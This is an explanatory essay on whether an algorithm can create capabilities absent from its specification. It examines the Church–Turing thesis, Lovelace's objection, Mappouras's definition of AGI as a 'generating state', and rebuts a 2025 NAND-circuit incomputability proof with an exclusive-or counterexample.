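# Whether an algorithm can create functionality absent from its own specification, and why some define AGI as incomputable

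## Algorithms, the Church–Turing thesis and what "already in the program" can mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that would match human intelligence. In *On the Computability of Artificial General Intelligence*, Mappouras and Rossides (2025) claim to have proved that no computer program can have it. They define AGI as the ability to innovate in a field so as to unlock functional capabilities that nobody knew before. They argue that no algorithm can show a functional capability that was not already in it, and that an AI model can only show the capabilities it has, or combine and permute them. The argument depends heavily on the words "already in it", which can mean more than one thing. Separating the meanings takes a few ideas from the theory of computation, most of them from the 1930s.

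### An algorithm, a machine and a four-line program

An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that someone can carry out mechanically. Logicians call this an "effective method", and the philosopher Jack Copeland gives four conditions for it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997). The instructions are exact and finite in number. Followed without error, they produce the result after finitely many steps. A person could in principle follow them with only paper and pencil. Following them takes no insight, intuition or ingenuity. The last condition is probably why the 2025 claim sounds plausible at first, since rote work does not seem able to produce anything new.

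In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing replaced this informal notion with an exact one, an imaginary device now called a Turing machine. It has a tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol, and a scanner that reads one square at a time. The scanner is always in one of a finite number of internal states, and a table fixes what it does for each combination of state and symbol. A machine following the table below adds one to a binary number (one written with only 0s and 1s). It starts in state 1, at the rightmost digit.

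| State | Symbol read | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | left | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | stay | 2 |
| 1 | blank | 1 | stay | 2 |

Given 1011 (eleven), the machine carries by changing the last two 1s to 0s, then changes the 0 to their left to a 1 and enters state 2. The table has no lines for state 2, so the machine stops with 1100 (twelve) on the tape.

A function assigns an output to each input, and it is computable if some Turing machine gives the right output for every input. Adding one is computable, but most functions are not, because there are more functions than programs. One can number the possible programs first, second, third and so on, but Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that no such numbering can cover the real numbers, and every real number has its own function, which returns its *n*th digit. "Incomputable" means that no Turing machine computes the function,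 however much time and memory it has. Incomputability is a property of functions, so anyone who calls AGI incomputable needs to specify which function AGI is.

The table above is itself just a string of symbols, and one could write it on a tape. Turing used this to describe a universal machine, a single fixed machine that reads a description of any other Turing machine and then does whatever that other machine would have done. In outline, its program needs four lines:

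1. Set the state to 1 and look at the rightmost symbol of the data.
2. Find the line of the table that matches the current state and symbol. If there is none, stop.
3. Write, move and change state as that line directs.
4. Go back to step 2.

These four lines are the interpreter. With the adding table and 1011 on its tape, it produces 1100. Swapping the 0s and 1s in the first two lines of the table makes the same interpreter subtract one from any number above zero. Copeland describes the universal machine as a bare-bones logical model of almost every modern digital computer.

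### What the Church–Turing thesis claims

The Church–Turing thesis links the informal notion of an algorithm to the exact one. It holds that a Turing machine can compute every function whose values someone can obtain by an effective method. Alonzo Church independently arrived at an equivalent claim using a quite different formalism that didn't involve machines. The converse, that there is an effective method for every function a Turing machine can compute, is easy to accept because a person can work through a table like the one above by hand.

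The evidence for the thesis is strong. Every serious attempt to define effective calculation exactly has picked out the same class of functions. Turing also argued for it directly, starting from what a human clerk does when calculating. The clerk can tell apart only finitely many symbols, take in only a limited number of squares at a glance, and be in only finitely many relevant states of mind. A Turing machine can therefore compute anything the clerk can.

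Even so, the thesis is not a theorem, or at least not an uncontested one. Some logicians, including Wilfried Sieg and Saul Kripke, hold that a tightened version of one of Turing's arguments proves it. But as Copeland explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a proof has to start from axioms about effective calculation, and the claim that those axioms capture the notion is a further thesis that nobody has proved. In *The Church-Turing Thesis* (*Communications of the ACM*, 2019), Copeland and Shagrir agree with Turing that all arguments for his thesis are fundamentally appeals to intuition, but they still regard those arguments as more than sufficient to establish it.

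The Church–Turing thesis concerns what a person can do by rote, but people often read it more broadly. *The Mode of Computing* (2019), for instance, presents it as the claim that the Turing machine is the most powerful computing machine anyone could define. The physical Church–Turing thesis is a stronger claim, that a computer can simulate every physical process. David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram each proposed a version in 1985, and Copeland and Shagrir state it as the claim that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any chosen accuracy. Copeland writes in an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* that neither Church nor Turing formulated or endorsed such a claim. Piccinini's *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis* (2011) also separates the physical thesis from the mathematical one that the original arguments support.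 He defends only a modest physical version, that physical systems cannot compute anything a Turing machine cannot.

This physical thesis is not a theorem either, and the evidence for it is much thinner. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that a system obeying the ordinary three-dimensional wave equation can start from computable conditions and evolve in a way that no Turing machine can calculate. Nobody knows whether those starting conditions could occur in nature. Copeland and Shagrir find no evidence that even the strongest physical version is false of the actual universe, but they think it is premature to call it true. In *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, Wolpert (2024) nonetheless uses the thesis to connect computer science with physics when he asks whether our universe could be a simulation.

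The difference between the two theses matters for AGI because a brain is a physical system. If the physical thesis holds, a Turing machine could simulate an inventor at work, so a proof that no algorithm can innovate would seem to apply to the inventor too. The original thesis does not have this consequence, since it covers people only while they calculate by rote. Mappouras and Rossides accept that their result has implications for the origins of human intelligence. Anyone who exempts people from that result must suppose that brains do something no Turing machine can simulate, and the possibility of uncomputable physics would not show that they do.

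### Lovelace's remark and Turing's replies

The suspicion that a program can only hand back what people put into it is older than electronic computers. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage planned but never completed. The engine, she wrote, "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything"; it would carry out any task, so long as people knew what instructions to give it. (A later test of machine creativity, the Lovelace Test, takes its name from her.)

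Lovelace's claim still allowed the engine to find answers nobody knew, as long as somebody knew the method. In the same note she worked out how it could compute the Bernoulli numbers, an endless sequence of fractions used in analysis, and observed that twenty-five operation cards would be enough for all of them. Elsewhere in the notes she pointed out that the engine could solve a formula nobody had ever worked through, provided somebody knew which operations to perform.

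One of Turing's several replies in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) addresses the complaint that a machine can never do anything really new. He asked who could be certain that their own original work was not the growth of a seed planted by teaching, or the effect of following well-known general principles. This is a fair question, but it casts doubt on human originality without doing much to show that machines can be original.

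Turing thought Lovelace's objection was stronger as the claim that "a machine can never take us by surprise", but he denied it. Machines often surprised him, mostly because he had not calculated carefully enough what they would do. He had also set up a small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that replied to one sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its replies to untried numbers. He thought the opposing view rested on the false assumption that a mind that knows a fact also knows all its consequences.

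Surprise only partly answers Lovelace. It depends on the observer and how much they have calculated beforehand, so it cannot alone establish that a program originated something. Turing expected his critic to attribute the surprise to a creative act by the observer, and replied that being surprised by a person or a book takes just as much of a creative act. That seems right, but it favors neither side. His remark about consequences is more useful, because it implies that someone can have a program without having everything that follows from it.

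Turing also replied that the Analytical Engine was a universal machine, so with enough storage and speed it could mimic any discrete-state machine, meaning any machine that moves in definite steps between distinct states. He claimed only that if one such machine can originate something, the engine could have done so too. Lovelace therefore could not have known that her remark was true just from knowing how the engine worked.

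Turing's last reply was that machines can learn. Instead of writing a program for an adult mind, he suggested writing a much simpler one for a child's and then teaching it, partly by reward and punishment. He recognised that this seems paradoxical, because a machine's rules should describe how it will react whatever happens to it, which seems to leave nothing for learning to change. He answered that the rules which change are of a humbler kind, "claiming only an ephemeral validity", and suggested a comparison with the Constitution of the United States. Similarly, the interpreter's four lines never change, but the table on the tape can, and the machine's behaviour changes with it. Turing added that the teacher of such a machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the machine does only what we know how to order it to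 do.

### Three ways for a capability to be in a program

Here, a capability is a mapping from inputs to outputs that a system can carry out reliably. Adding one to a binary number is an example, and the question is whether the interpreter contains that capability.

A capability is *explicit* in a program when the program's text spells out how to perform it, as the adding table does for addition. Addition is not explicit in the interpreter, because its four lines contain nothing about numbers, carrying, or the digits 0 and 1.

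It is also not *derivable* from the interpreter, if *derivable* means that the interpreter produces it when run with no input. On an empty tape, the interpreter looks for a matching line at step 2, finds none and stops.

But it is *reachable*, meaning that some input makes the program do it. If the adding table is on the tape, the interpreter adds one to any number that follows. Adding one is therefore reachable in the interpreter but not explicit in it. Subtracting one is reachable in the same way, and because the machine is universal, so is every other computable function, including those nobody has thought of yet.

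Nobody has to write the table that supplies the capability, although somebody did in this example. Turing mentions the problem of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A search that starts at 51 and tries each number in turn reaches 81 on the thirty-first attempt. The number 81 appears nowhere in the instructions for the search, but it can be derived from them.

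The same kind of search can go through tables to find a capability rather than an answer like 81. There are 18 × 18 × 18 = 5,832 tables with a single working state and the symbols 0, 1 and blank, because each table has three lines and each line allows eighteen choices (three symbols to write, three moves including staying put, and either carrying on or stopping). A program can use the interpreter to run each table in turn, for at most a hundred steps, on four test cases: 0 should give 1, 1 should give 10, 10 should give 11, and 11 should give 100. It keeps the first table that passes all four. Every table of this size that passes adds one correctly to binary numbers of any length. The program needs no input to find such a table, and its text contains the four answers but no method of addition. Turing similarly described learning as a search for a form of behaviour that will satisfy the teacher.

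In the derivable sense, the ability was in the search program all along, because the candidates and the tests settled the outcome before it started. The ability was not explicitly in the program, so the general claim that no algorithm can show a capability that was not already in it is false in the explicit sense. If "in it" means reachable, the claim is true, but only because anything a program does is something that some input, possibly an empty one, makes it do. On that reading, the interpreter already contains every invention that a computer could make.

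Where the program ends and the input begins is also partly a matter of convention. If we print the adding table below the interpreter's four lines and call the whole sheet the program, adding one becomes explicit in the program, although the machine's behavior is unchanged. Trained neural networks raise the same difficulty on a much larger scale. Their code is short and general, and what they do depends mostly on their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which play the role of the table. Someone who counts the parameters as part of the specification will find much more in it than someone who counts only the code.

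## Definitions of general intelligence as the creation of new functionality

Mappouras and Rossides take their definition of AGI from earlier work, and Mappouras (2025) sets out the idea in detail in *Turing Test 2.0*. He wants a definition that applies to both people and machines and does not use human performance as the standard. Machines beat people at high-precision arithmetic and exact repetition, and he sees no reason why the tasks people do better should be the ones that reveal intelligence. For example, he writes that Euclid showed general intelligence by inventing his algorithm for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, but nobody thinks a program running it is generally intelligent. The definition therefore has to distinguish inventing an algorithm from running one.

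### Functional and non-functional information

Mappouras starts from John Searle's 1980 thought experiment, the Chinese Room. A man who reads only English sits in a locked room and answers notes in Chinese by following English instructions for manipulating the characters. Mappouras calls the instructions functional information because they enable the man to do something. The meaning of the notes is non-functional information because the man can't act on it, even if a note explains how to get out of the room.

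Every system, on this account, has a set F of functional information and a set N of non-functional information. Either can take the form of stored instructions or the parameters of a neural network. What separates them is whether the system can already use the information to perform a task. Mappouras then describes three states a system can be in. (In the table, ∪ joins two sets, ⊆ means "is part of", and i ∩ F = ∅ means that i and F have nothing in common.)

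| State | What happens | Functional information afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Static | The system uses F to perform a task, perhaps with N as input | F |
| Training | A teacher with functional information T passes on some of it, t ⊆ T | F ∪ t |
| Generating | The system extracts new functional information i from N, where i ∩ F = ∅ | F ∪ i |

Giving the man a second set of instructions, for answering notes in Greek, is training. He is in the generating state if he works out what the Chinese characters mean just by watching how they recur. "Teacher" here includes textbooks, videos and the data developers use to train an AI model.

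Mappouras defines general intelligence as the ability to operate in the generating state. He acknowledges that nobody knows what process takes place in that state, so his definition describes only the result. So far, the definition does not rule out that the process is an ordinary search.

### The threshold and the rules for testing it

The General Intelligence Threshold is the minimum a system must do to qualify as generally intelligent. Without getting it from an external source, the system must generate new functional information i, in any amount, and use it to do something it could not do before. It must also keep i and use it whenever the same task comes up, so a lucky guess doesn't count.

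To build a test, the examiner picks a task that the system can perform only if it has i, and follows three rules:

1. i is part of the system's non-functional information (i ⊆ N).
2. i is not part of its functional information (i ∩ F = ∅).
3. The system receives no other information from outside, except whether each attempt at the task passed or failed.

A system that passes any one such test has general intelligence. Failing a test does not prove that a system lacks it, because the system might pass on a later attempt or pass a different test.

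Mappouras's threshold uses the word "general" unusually, since one new ability in one field is enough to meet it. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) takes almost the opposite view. It defines AGI for a system relative to a range of tasks and how often each comes up, a performance standard and a resource budget, none of which Mappouras's threshold specifies. The paper concludes that claims of general intelligence are ill-posed if they leave out the mix of tasks.

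The threshold is also lower than it sounds. In the Mind Matters podcast *The Challenge of Definitively Proving Creativity in AI*, host Robert J. Marks mentions a monkey that works out how to knock down hanging bananas with a stick. If nobody taught the monkey and it does the same thing the next day, it seems to satisfy all three rules. Yet Mappouras had just applied a much stricter standard than the one in his paper, arguing that animals do not advance as humans do because a dog never builds on its tricks and an ape that has learned sign language would probably not use it to found a society.

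Mappouras acknowledges that the main practical difficulty is checking the second rule. Outsiders cannot list everything that training has put into a large language model. In his own image-generation tests, he relied on the requested pictures being rare online. He also proposes a "single discipline test", in which developers train a model only on, say, music up to about 1800 and see whether it produces a later genre. He says later material could still get into the training data by accident.

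### Turing and the Enigma messages

Mappouras's main illustration of the generating state is Alan Turing's wartime work on Enigma, the German cipher machine. Turing knew how the machine enciphered messages (F) and had the intercepted traffic (N). With F alone, he could not decrypt the messages before the Germans changed the settings the next day. He realised that certain phrases, such as names, dates and weather reports, recurred often, and that targeting these "cribs" would greatly reduce the work. This realisation is i, and it became part of F because Turing used it from then on.

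The example shows that speed counts as functionality. Given unlimited time, Turing could have decrypted any message by trying every setting, but the cribs let him decrypt messages within the day.

It is less clear that i was in N. Mappouras writes that the cribs were always present in the encrypted communications. But Enigma changed its substitution with every letter typed, so a repeated German phrase did not show up as a repeated string in the ciphertext. Someone who expects a weather report in a message learned to do so from earlier decrypted messages or from what people knew of German routine. If we put that knowledge into N as well, the example fits the rules. But whoever sets up such a test has a lot of freedom to decide which parts of a person's knowledge were already functional.

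### Does the growth of knowledge require a generating state?

Mappouras argues that the generating state must exist because training alone cannot increase the total functional information held by all systems, which is the union of their sets F. When a teacher passes t to a student, the student's set grows, but t was already in the teacher's set, so the union stays the same. The union can also shrink if systems forget or disappear. Since human science, technology and art have grown, there must be some way other than training for a system to gain functional information.

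This is correct as set theory, but Mappouras also concludes that the total *functionality* would stay constant, which does not follow. Suppose one person knows how to grind lenses and another knows how to make long, rigid tubes. If each teaches the other, the union of what they know hasn't changed, but either of them can now build a telescope, which neither could do before. One can reply that the telescope was already implicit in the union, since Mappouras and Rossides do not count combinations as new capabilities. If so, some of the growth in human technology was combination too, which makes that growth weaker evidence for a separate generating state than it first appears. The argument therefore depends on how much of human invention is combination, which is an open question.

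The other assumption is that functional information always comes from a teacher who has it. But a child who burns a hand on a stove learns to avoid stoves without a teacher. Mappouras allows for this kind of learning when he writes that a system in the generating state can analyse data from its surroundings and extract new understanding from them. The total functional information can then grow because the world keeps supplying material that nobody yet knows how to use.

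That makes the argument more convincing, but it is hard to reconcile with the third rule. Human knowledge grew largely because people gathered new information by running experiments and building instruments. A scientist who needs the result of one more experiment is in the generating state as Mappouras describes it, yet would break the third rule by running the experiment during a test. So the growth of knowledge supports a generating state that is open to the environment, but it gives no reason to think a person or machine can keep generating functional information from a fixed stock.

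In another respect, the third rule is lenient. Pass-or-fail feedback is outside information, and it can be enough on its own to find the answer. A system that tries the candidates on a finite list one by one will eventually reach the right one if someone tells it when to stop. It can then store that answer and succeed every time.

### A program that breaks a cipher

A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another according to a fixed key. There are 26! = 26 × 25 × … × 1 possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶. A computer trying a billion keys a second would need nearly thirteen billion years to go through them all.

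A short program can do much better with a table of how often each pair of letters occurs in English. It works as follows:

1. Choose a key at random, decipher the message with it, and score how closely the letter pairs in the result match English.
2. Swap two letters in the key and score the new result. Keep the swap if the score goes up.
3. When none of the 325 possible swaps helps, record the key and start again from another random one.
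4. After a set number of restarts, save the key with the best score.

This usually finds the key, or something very close to it, within seconds on a message of several hundred letters. The program can then decrypt any message in the same key without searching.

If i is the key, the encrypted message and the statistics of English determine it, roughly as the German traffic and some background knowledge determined the cribs. The key appears nowhere in the program. The program received nothing else from outside and didn't use the feedback that the third rule allows. It can now consistently do something it could not do before. By the rules as written, a program of perhaps fifty lines has crossed the General Intelligence Threshold.

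Hardly anyone would accept that. The natural objection is that the program could already break substitution ciphers, so the key is merely an output. But Turing could already notice and exploit regularities before he worked on Enigma, and the cribs could be an output of that ability. If having a routine that finds i counts as already having i, Turing fails the second rule for the same reason as the program. Treating them differently requires a reason to exclude his routine from F, and the definition doesn't include one.

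The program found a single key, while Turing found a method that worked against new settings day after day. But programs can search for methods too. In Mind Matters' *A New Test to Measure Understanding in AI Models*, Mappouras describes a system that can find an item in a list and then learns that the list is sorted. It should arrive at binary search, which checks the middle item, discards the half that cannot contain the target, and repeats. A program could generate short procedures, run them on sorted lists, and keep the fastest one that always works, much as the search through 5,832 tables found one that adds. It might take a very long time to reach binary search. If it got there, the same objection would apply one level up, because the routine for generating and testing procedures was in F from the start.

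Whether a program passes therefore depends on what "not in F" means. If it means only that F does not explicitly contain i, the cipher program passes. If it means that i cannot be derived from F and N together, no deterministic program can pass without feedback, because everything such a program produces follows from what it started with. Feedback only adds another input from which the result follows. This second reading makes AGI incomputable by definition.

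In the 2025 podcast with Marks, Mappouras agreed that he saw no path to designing creative software. But he wanted to leave the possibility open, because otherwise critics would reply that his definition made AGI impossible. He told Mind Matters that a machine crossing the threshold would mean that human creativity "is just an algorithm", and that the next step was to find out whether general intelligence, so defined, could be mapped to an algorithm. The incomputability proof is an attempt to answer that question, and it can be informative only if the definition leaves both answers possible.

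### The Lovelace Tests

One way to exclude the cipher program is to say that its author understood exactly what it would do. The Lovelace Test uses this idea. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001) proposed it in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* because they thought Turing's imitation game rewarded trickery. *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (Riedl, 2014) lists the original test's conditions. An artificial agent passes if it produces an output through a process it can repeat, rather than a hardware fluke, and neither its designer nor anyone else with the designer's knowledge and resources can explain how it did so.

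The cipher program clearly fails the test, and perhaps every other program does too. Riedl reports the criticism that no agent can pass, because anyone able to build the agent could also explain its output given enough time. Learning does not help, because the designer can work out what data would have led to the result. Bringsjord would not necessarily consider this a defect. He told Vice that if intelligence includes the most autonomous sort of free will, it is extremely hard to see how machines will ever achieve it. The article describes the possibility that no machine will ever pass as the point of the test.

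Mappouras has two objections to the test. First, a designer who deliberately built a creative machine could explain its creativity by pointing to the design, so the machine would fail the test. Second, nobody has said how much an explanation must contain. If Newton got gravity from a falling apple, it is unclear whether saying that he saw the apple and extracted a pattern explains his theory. These are good objections, but the second also applies to Mappouras's own rules, since it is just as unclear how much F may contain before i counts as part of it.

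The Lovelace Test also depends as much on the designer's understanding as on the machine. Engineers often cannot explain in detail how a large neural network arrived at a particular output. If that is enough to pass, a network may pass now and fail later, without any change in what it does, because somebody has developed better tools for examining it. Marks, who favours the test, would also require anyone claiming a pass to search the training material and show that the output was not already there.

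Riedl's Lovelace 2.0 drops the requirement that nobody can explain the output. A human evaluator chooses a type of artifact, such as a story or a painting, and any number of constraints in ordinary language. In one of Riedl's examples, the agent must write a story in which a boy falls in love with a girl, aliens abduct him, and she saves the world with the help of a talking cat. The agent passes if the evaluator is satisfied that the result meets the constraints. A referee rules out combinations that would be unrealistic for an average person. Evaluators add constraints one at a time until the agent fails. The agent's score is the average number of rounds it passes per evaluator, and Riedl sets no threshold above which it counts as intelligent.

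The constraints are meant to make the agent produce something novel, but the result doesn't have to be better than an unskilled amateur's, and the agent doesn't have to gain any ability in the process. An agent that could already write what was requested at the start can score highly without entering Mappouras's generating state. Riedl measures how wide a range of requests a system can meet, which is closer to the ordinary meaning of "general".

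### Learning new skills and surprising an observer

François Chollet's 2019 definition concerns change in the system itself. According to *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025), Chollet defines intelligence as a measure of the ability to generalise and acquire new skills, and an AGI can do this at least as well as a human. Chollet also considers how much a system knew beforehand and how much experience it needed. The cipher program would get very little credit because it acquires one narrow skill, using a routine and a table of letter frequencies that its author built in for that purpose. The definition does not require deciding whether the ability was "already in" the program, because prior knowledge lowers the score by degrees.

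Mappouras objects that Chollet's systems can get their new skills from human teachers, which places them in the training state. He also dislikes the comparison with people, whose abilities vary, and points out that practice raises scores on such tests without making anyone more intelligent. The first objection does not fit Chollet's own test puzzles very well. As Mappouras describes them on the podcast, the solver sees a few coloured grids that change according to an unstated rule, and has to find the rule and predict the next grid. The grids seem to correspond closely to N and the rule to i.

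The two approaches are even more similar above the threshold, where Mappouras ranks systems by efficiency. A system is more intelligent than another if it needs less information to generate i, or generates it faster from the same information. If he had also applied that measure below the threshold, the cipher program would have been a minor case at the bottom of a scale. He needs a sharp threshold because he wants a clear pass or fail, and anyone who hopes to prove that no algorithm can cross the threshold needs a sharp one too.

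In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead define novelty relative to an observer, who watches a system produce a series of artifacts and tries to predict later ones from those already seen. The series is novel if, wherever the observer stops learning, there are always later artifacts that the observer predicts less well. It is learnable if seeing more of it improves the predictions. A system is open-ended for that observer if its output is both novel and learnable. Random static isn't open-ended because seeing more of it doesn't improve the predictions. The cipher program isn't either, because it produces nothing new after it finds one key.

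Under this definition, a completely specified algorithm can be open-ended even if all its outputs can be derived from its program. It only has to keep producing artifacts that a particular observer finds novel and can learn from. Whether an algorithm qualifies therefore depends on the observer. Someone who could run a copy of a deterministic program in advance would predict every artifact perfectly and find none of them novel. Turing made a similar point about surprise, but Hughes and colleagues state exactly what the observer has to find surprising.

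### What developers mean by AGI

Mappouras and Rossides write that their definition best describes the sentiment of "AGI" as the leading AI developers use the term, but this is mostly wrong as a claim about definitions. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Most such work is not invention, so a system that did most paid work better than people, including accounting, translation and routine programming, would satisfy the charter even if it never produced a capability new to any of those fields.

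Other definitions of AGI are similar. Barfield's AFP report, *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really ‘coming into view’* (2025), describes it as human-or-better intelligence. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* says that experts have reached no consensus, and lists seven kinds of definition that a 2023 Google DeepMind paper identified in the academic literature. These include human-level performance on cognitive tasks, the ability to learn new tasks, and economically valuable work, but not the creation of previously unknown capabilities. Mappouras's *Turing Test 2.0* opens with the conventional definition, taken from a Google web page, of a system that can complete any cognitive function a human could. He finds this too vague, so he proposes a new one.

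The claim has some support, since people who run AI companies do talk about discovery. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said that systems able to generate entirely new hypotheses may arrive within five to ten years, according to the newsletter Forward Future. But he was forecasting what AI will do, not defining AGI as the ability to do it. Bennett goes further and defines AGI as an artificial scientist, a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist does. Human-level performance at every cognitive task would presumably include invention too, since some humans invent. In any case, people use the term loosely. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman has called AGI "a very sloppy term", according to *Artificial General Intelligence* in The Enlightened Spectator, another newsletter.

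Even within the innovation sense, the standard for what counts as new varies between sources. *Turing Test 2.0* requires functionality that is new to the system, so a student who works out binary search unaided qualifies, although programmers have used it for decades. The abstract of the incomputability paper refers to capabilities that are new and previously unknown in a field, which would exclude the student. Mind Matters' *Measuring Machine Intelligence Using Turing Test 2.0*, a summary of an earlier podcast with Mappouras, suggests that solving an open problem such as the Riemann Hypothesis would be strong evidence of crossing the threshold. Such a solution would be new to the world, but it would not settle whether the system already had the ability to find it. A proof that no algorithm can gain functionality has to settle that question.

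## The 2025 circuit proof that no algorithm gains new functionality

Mappouras and Rossides try to settle that question by looking at what algorithms are made of. A digital computer does everything using a large number of very simple logic elements, none of which looks creative. If combining them never yields more than the elements already had, no program can gain a capability it lacked.

The abstract of Mappouras and Rossides' paper gives the theorem but not the steps of its proof. The proof below is reconstructed from that abstract and an automatically generated summary, so the paper's wording and definitions may differ. Nobody seems to have published a reply, and the objections below are this report's own.

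### Building everything from one gate

The element in question is the NAND gate. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 0 only when both are 1. Other familiar logic operations are small arrangements of it:

- NOT x = NAND(x, x)
- x AND y = NAND(NAND(x, y), NAND(x, y))
- x OR y = NAND(NAND(x, x), NAND(y, y))

AND, OR and NOT are enough to build any function that takes a fixed number of bits and returns one bit. For each input that should give 1, AND and NOT can form a circuit that outputs 1 for that input alone. Joining these circuits with OR gives the whole function. If no input should give 1, the circuit can be x AND NOT x, which always outputs 0. A function with several output bits needs one such circuit for each bit.

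This is why an operation's ability to simulate a NAND gate is a common test of whether it can support universal computation, as *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) explains. The gates can be very crude. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how Claude Shannon implemented logic with electrical switches. Two switches in series make an AND gate, since current flows only if both are closed.

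### The proof in eight steps

1. A Turing machine can carry out every algorithm.
2. For any run of limited length, a circuit of finitely many NAND gates can do what the Turing machine does.
3. A wire creates no new functionality, because it only passes on its input. A single NAND gate creates none either, because all it ever does is NAND.
4. Suppose some circuit is creative, meaning that it shows a functional capability that was not already there. Take a creative circuit with the fewest gates possible, and call that number k. By step 3, k is at least 2.
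5. Split this circuit into a part with k − 1 gates and a part with one gate.
6. The new capability must come from one of the two parts.
7. It cannot come from the part with k − 1 gates, because no creative circuit has fewer than k. It cannot come from the single gate, by step 3.
8. So there is no creative circuit, and no algorithm is creative.

Step 1 comes from the Church–Turing thesis. The original thesis covers only what a person can do by rote, but the abstract claims to bound "any machine-computable process".

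A result by Turing's student Robin Gandy fills most of that gap. According to *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026), Gandy defined a class of discrete, deterministic machines by four principles. For example, a machine's parts cannot contain smaller parts without end, and only a region's finite neighbourhood can influence it. A Turing machine can simulate every machine that satisfies all four principles. Ordinary digital computers seem to fit this description well enough, so the proof's error is not in step 1.

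Step 2 can be proved without relying on the thesis. The proof uses a grid in which each row records the machine's tape after one more step. Each cell holds a symbol and, if the scanner is there, the machine's current state. The scanner moves at most one square per step, so what a cell holds in the next row depends only on the cell directly above and that cell's two neighbours. This is a fixed function of a few bits, so a fixed block of NAND gates can compute it. In t steps the scanner moves at most t squares from its starting point, so roughly 2t² copies of the block reproduce the whole run.

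This gives a separate circuit for each length of run, not one circuit for the algorithm. The three-line table that adds one to a binary number works on numbers of any length, but a circuit without memory has a fixed number of input wires. A complete translation needs either an infinite family of circuits or a finite circuit with unlimited memory. This hardly matters for actual machines, because their memory is limited. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* points out that these limits prevent real universal computers from running every algorithm a Turing machine could.

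### Testing the split with exclusive-or

Step 6 is the one that carries the weight, and a circuit with four gates is enough to test it. Exclusive-or is the function that outputs 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they are the same. These four gates compute it:

- a = NAND(x, y)
- b = NAND(x, a)
- c = NAND(y, a)
- d = NAND(b, c)

| x | y | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
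| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is exclusive-or. The first three gates don't compute it, since none of columns a, b and c matches it. The fourth gate doesn't compute it on its own either, because a NAND gate outputs 1 when both inputs are 0, and exclusive-or outputs 0. So the whole circuit has a capability that neither part has.

Four is also the smallest number of gates that works, so this exactly parallels the proof. Suppose three were enough. The last gate must output 0 when x and y are equal, so both its inputs must be 1 in those two cases. Neither input can be x or y, because each is 0 when both are 0. Neither can come from the first gate, because its only possible inputs are x and y, so it outputs 0 when both are 1. Both inputs must therefore come from the second gate, which must output 1 exactly when x and y are equal.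 To output 0 when they differ, the second gate must have two inputs that are 1 whenever x and y differ, and the only such signal available is NAND(x, y). But NAND(x, y) is also 1 when x and y are both 0, so the second gate outputs 0 in that case instead of 1. Three gates are therefore not enough, and the same reasoning rules out two.

Steps 3 to 8 can be tested by replacing "is creative" with "computes exclusive-or" throughout. Neither a wire nor a single gate computes exclusive-or. The smallest circuit that does has four gates, and when we split it into three and one, neither part computes it. Step 6 would then imply that no circuit computes exclusive-or. The circuit above does, so step 6 can't be a general truth about what circuits can do.

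The inputs x and y determine the answer before any gate has acted, so the fact that b and c together also determine it doesn't show that the first three gates did nearly all the computation. If a part had a capability whenever its signals contained enough information to fix the answer, two bare wires carrying x and y would have every capability that any function of x and y could provide. Mappouras introduced the distinction between functional and non-functional information to avoid this conclusion. For example, the man in the Chinese Room holds notes containing instructions for escaping, but he still can't escape.

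The split leaves out the wiring between the parts. Suppose we keep the same four gates but feed x twice into the second and y twice into the third, so that b = NAND(x, x) and c = NAND(y, y). Then d is x OR y, and the first gate's output goes unused. Moving two connections has changed the function from exclusive-or to OR, although the list of gates is the same. The premise in step 3, that no single wire creates anything, is true, but it covers only one wire taken alone, and the function depends on how all the connections fit together.

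### When this kind of proof works

Arguing from a smallest counterexample is a valid method, and it can prove that some circuits will never have a certain capability. For example, AND and OR gates are both monotone, which means that changing an input from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. If some circuit built only from these gates were not monotone, there would be a smallest such circuit. Every signal entering its last gate would come from a smaller circuit and so would be monotone. A monotone gate with monotone inputs gives a monotone output, so the whole circuit would be monotone, which is a contradiction. Circuits built only from AND and OR gates therefore cannot compute NOT or exclusive-or, which are not monotone.

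This is a real limit on what combination can achieve, and the argument for it has the same outline as the 2025 proof. But it also gives a reason why the whole must share the property if the parts do. Step 6 needs a similar reason for "has no new functionality", and exclusive-or shows that none exists if functionality means the function a circuit computes.

Using NAND makes the argument harder for Mappouras and Rossides. They need to represent every algorithm as a circuit, so they need a gate from which any circuit can be built. But combinations of such a gate can compute any Boolean function, while combinations of AND and OR can compute only a narrower class. With a weaker set of gates, they could prove that some functions can't be built from any combination, but the proof would no longer cover all algorithms.

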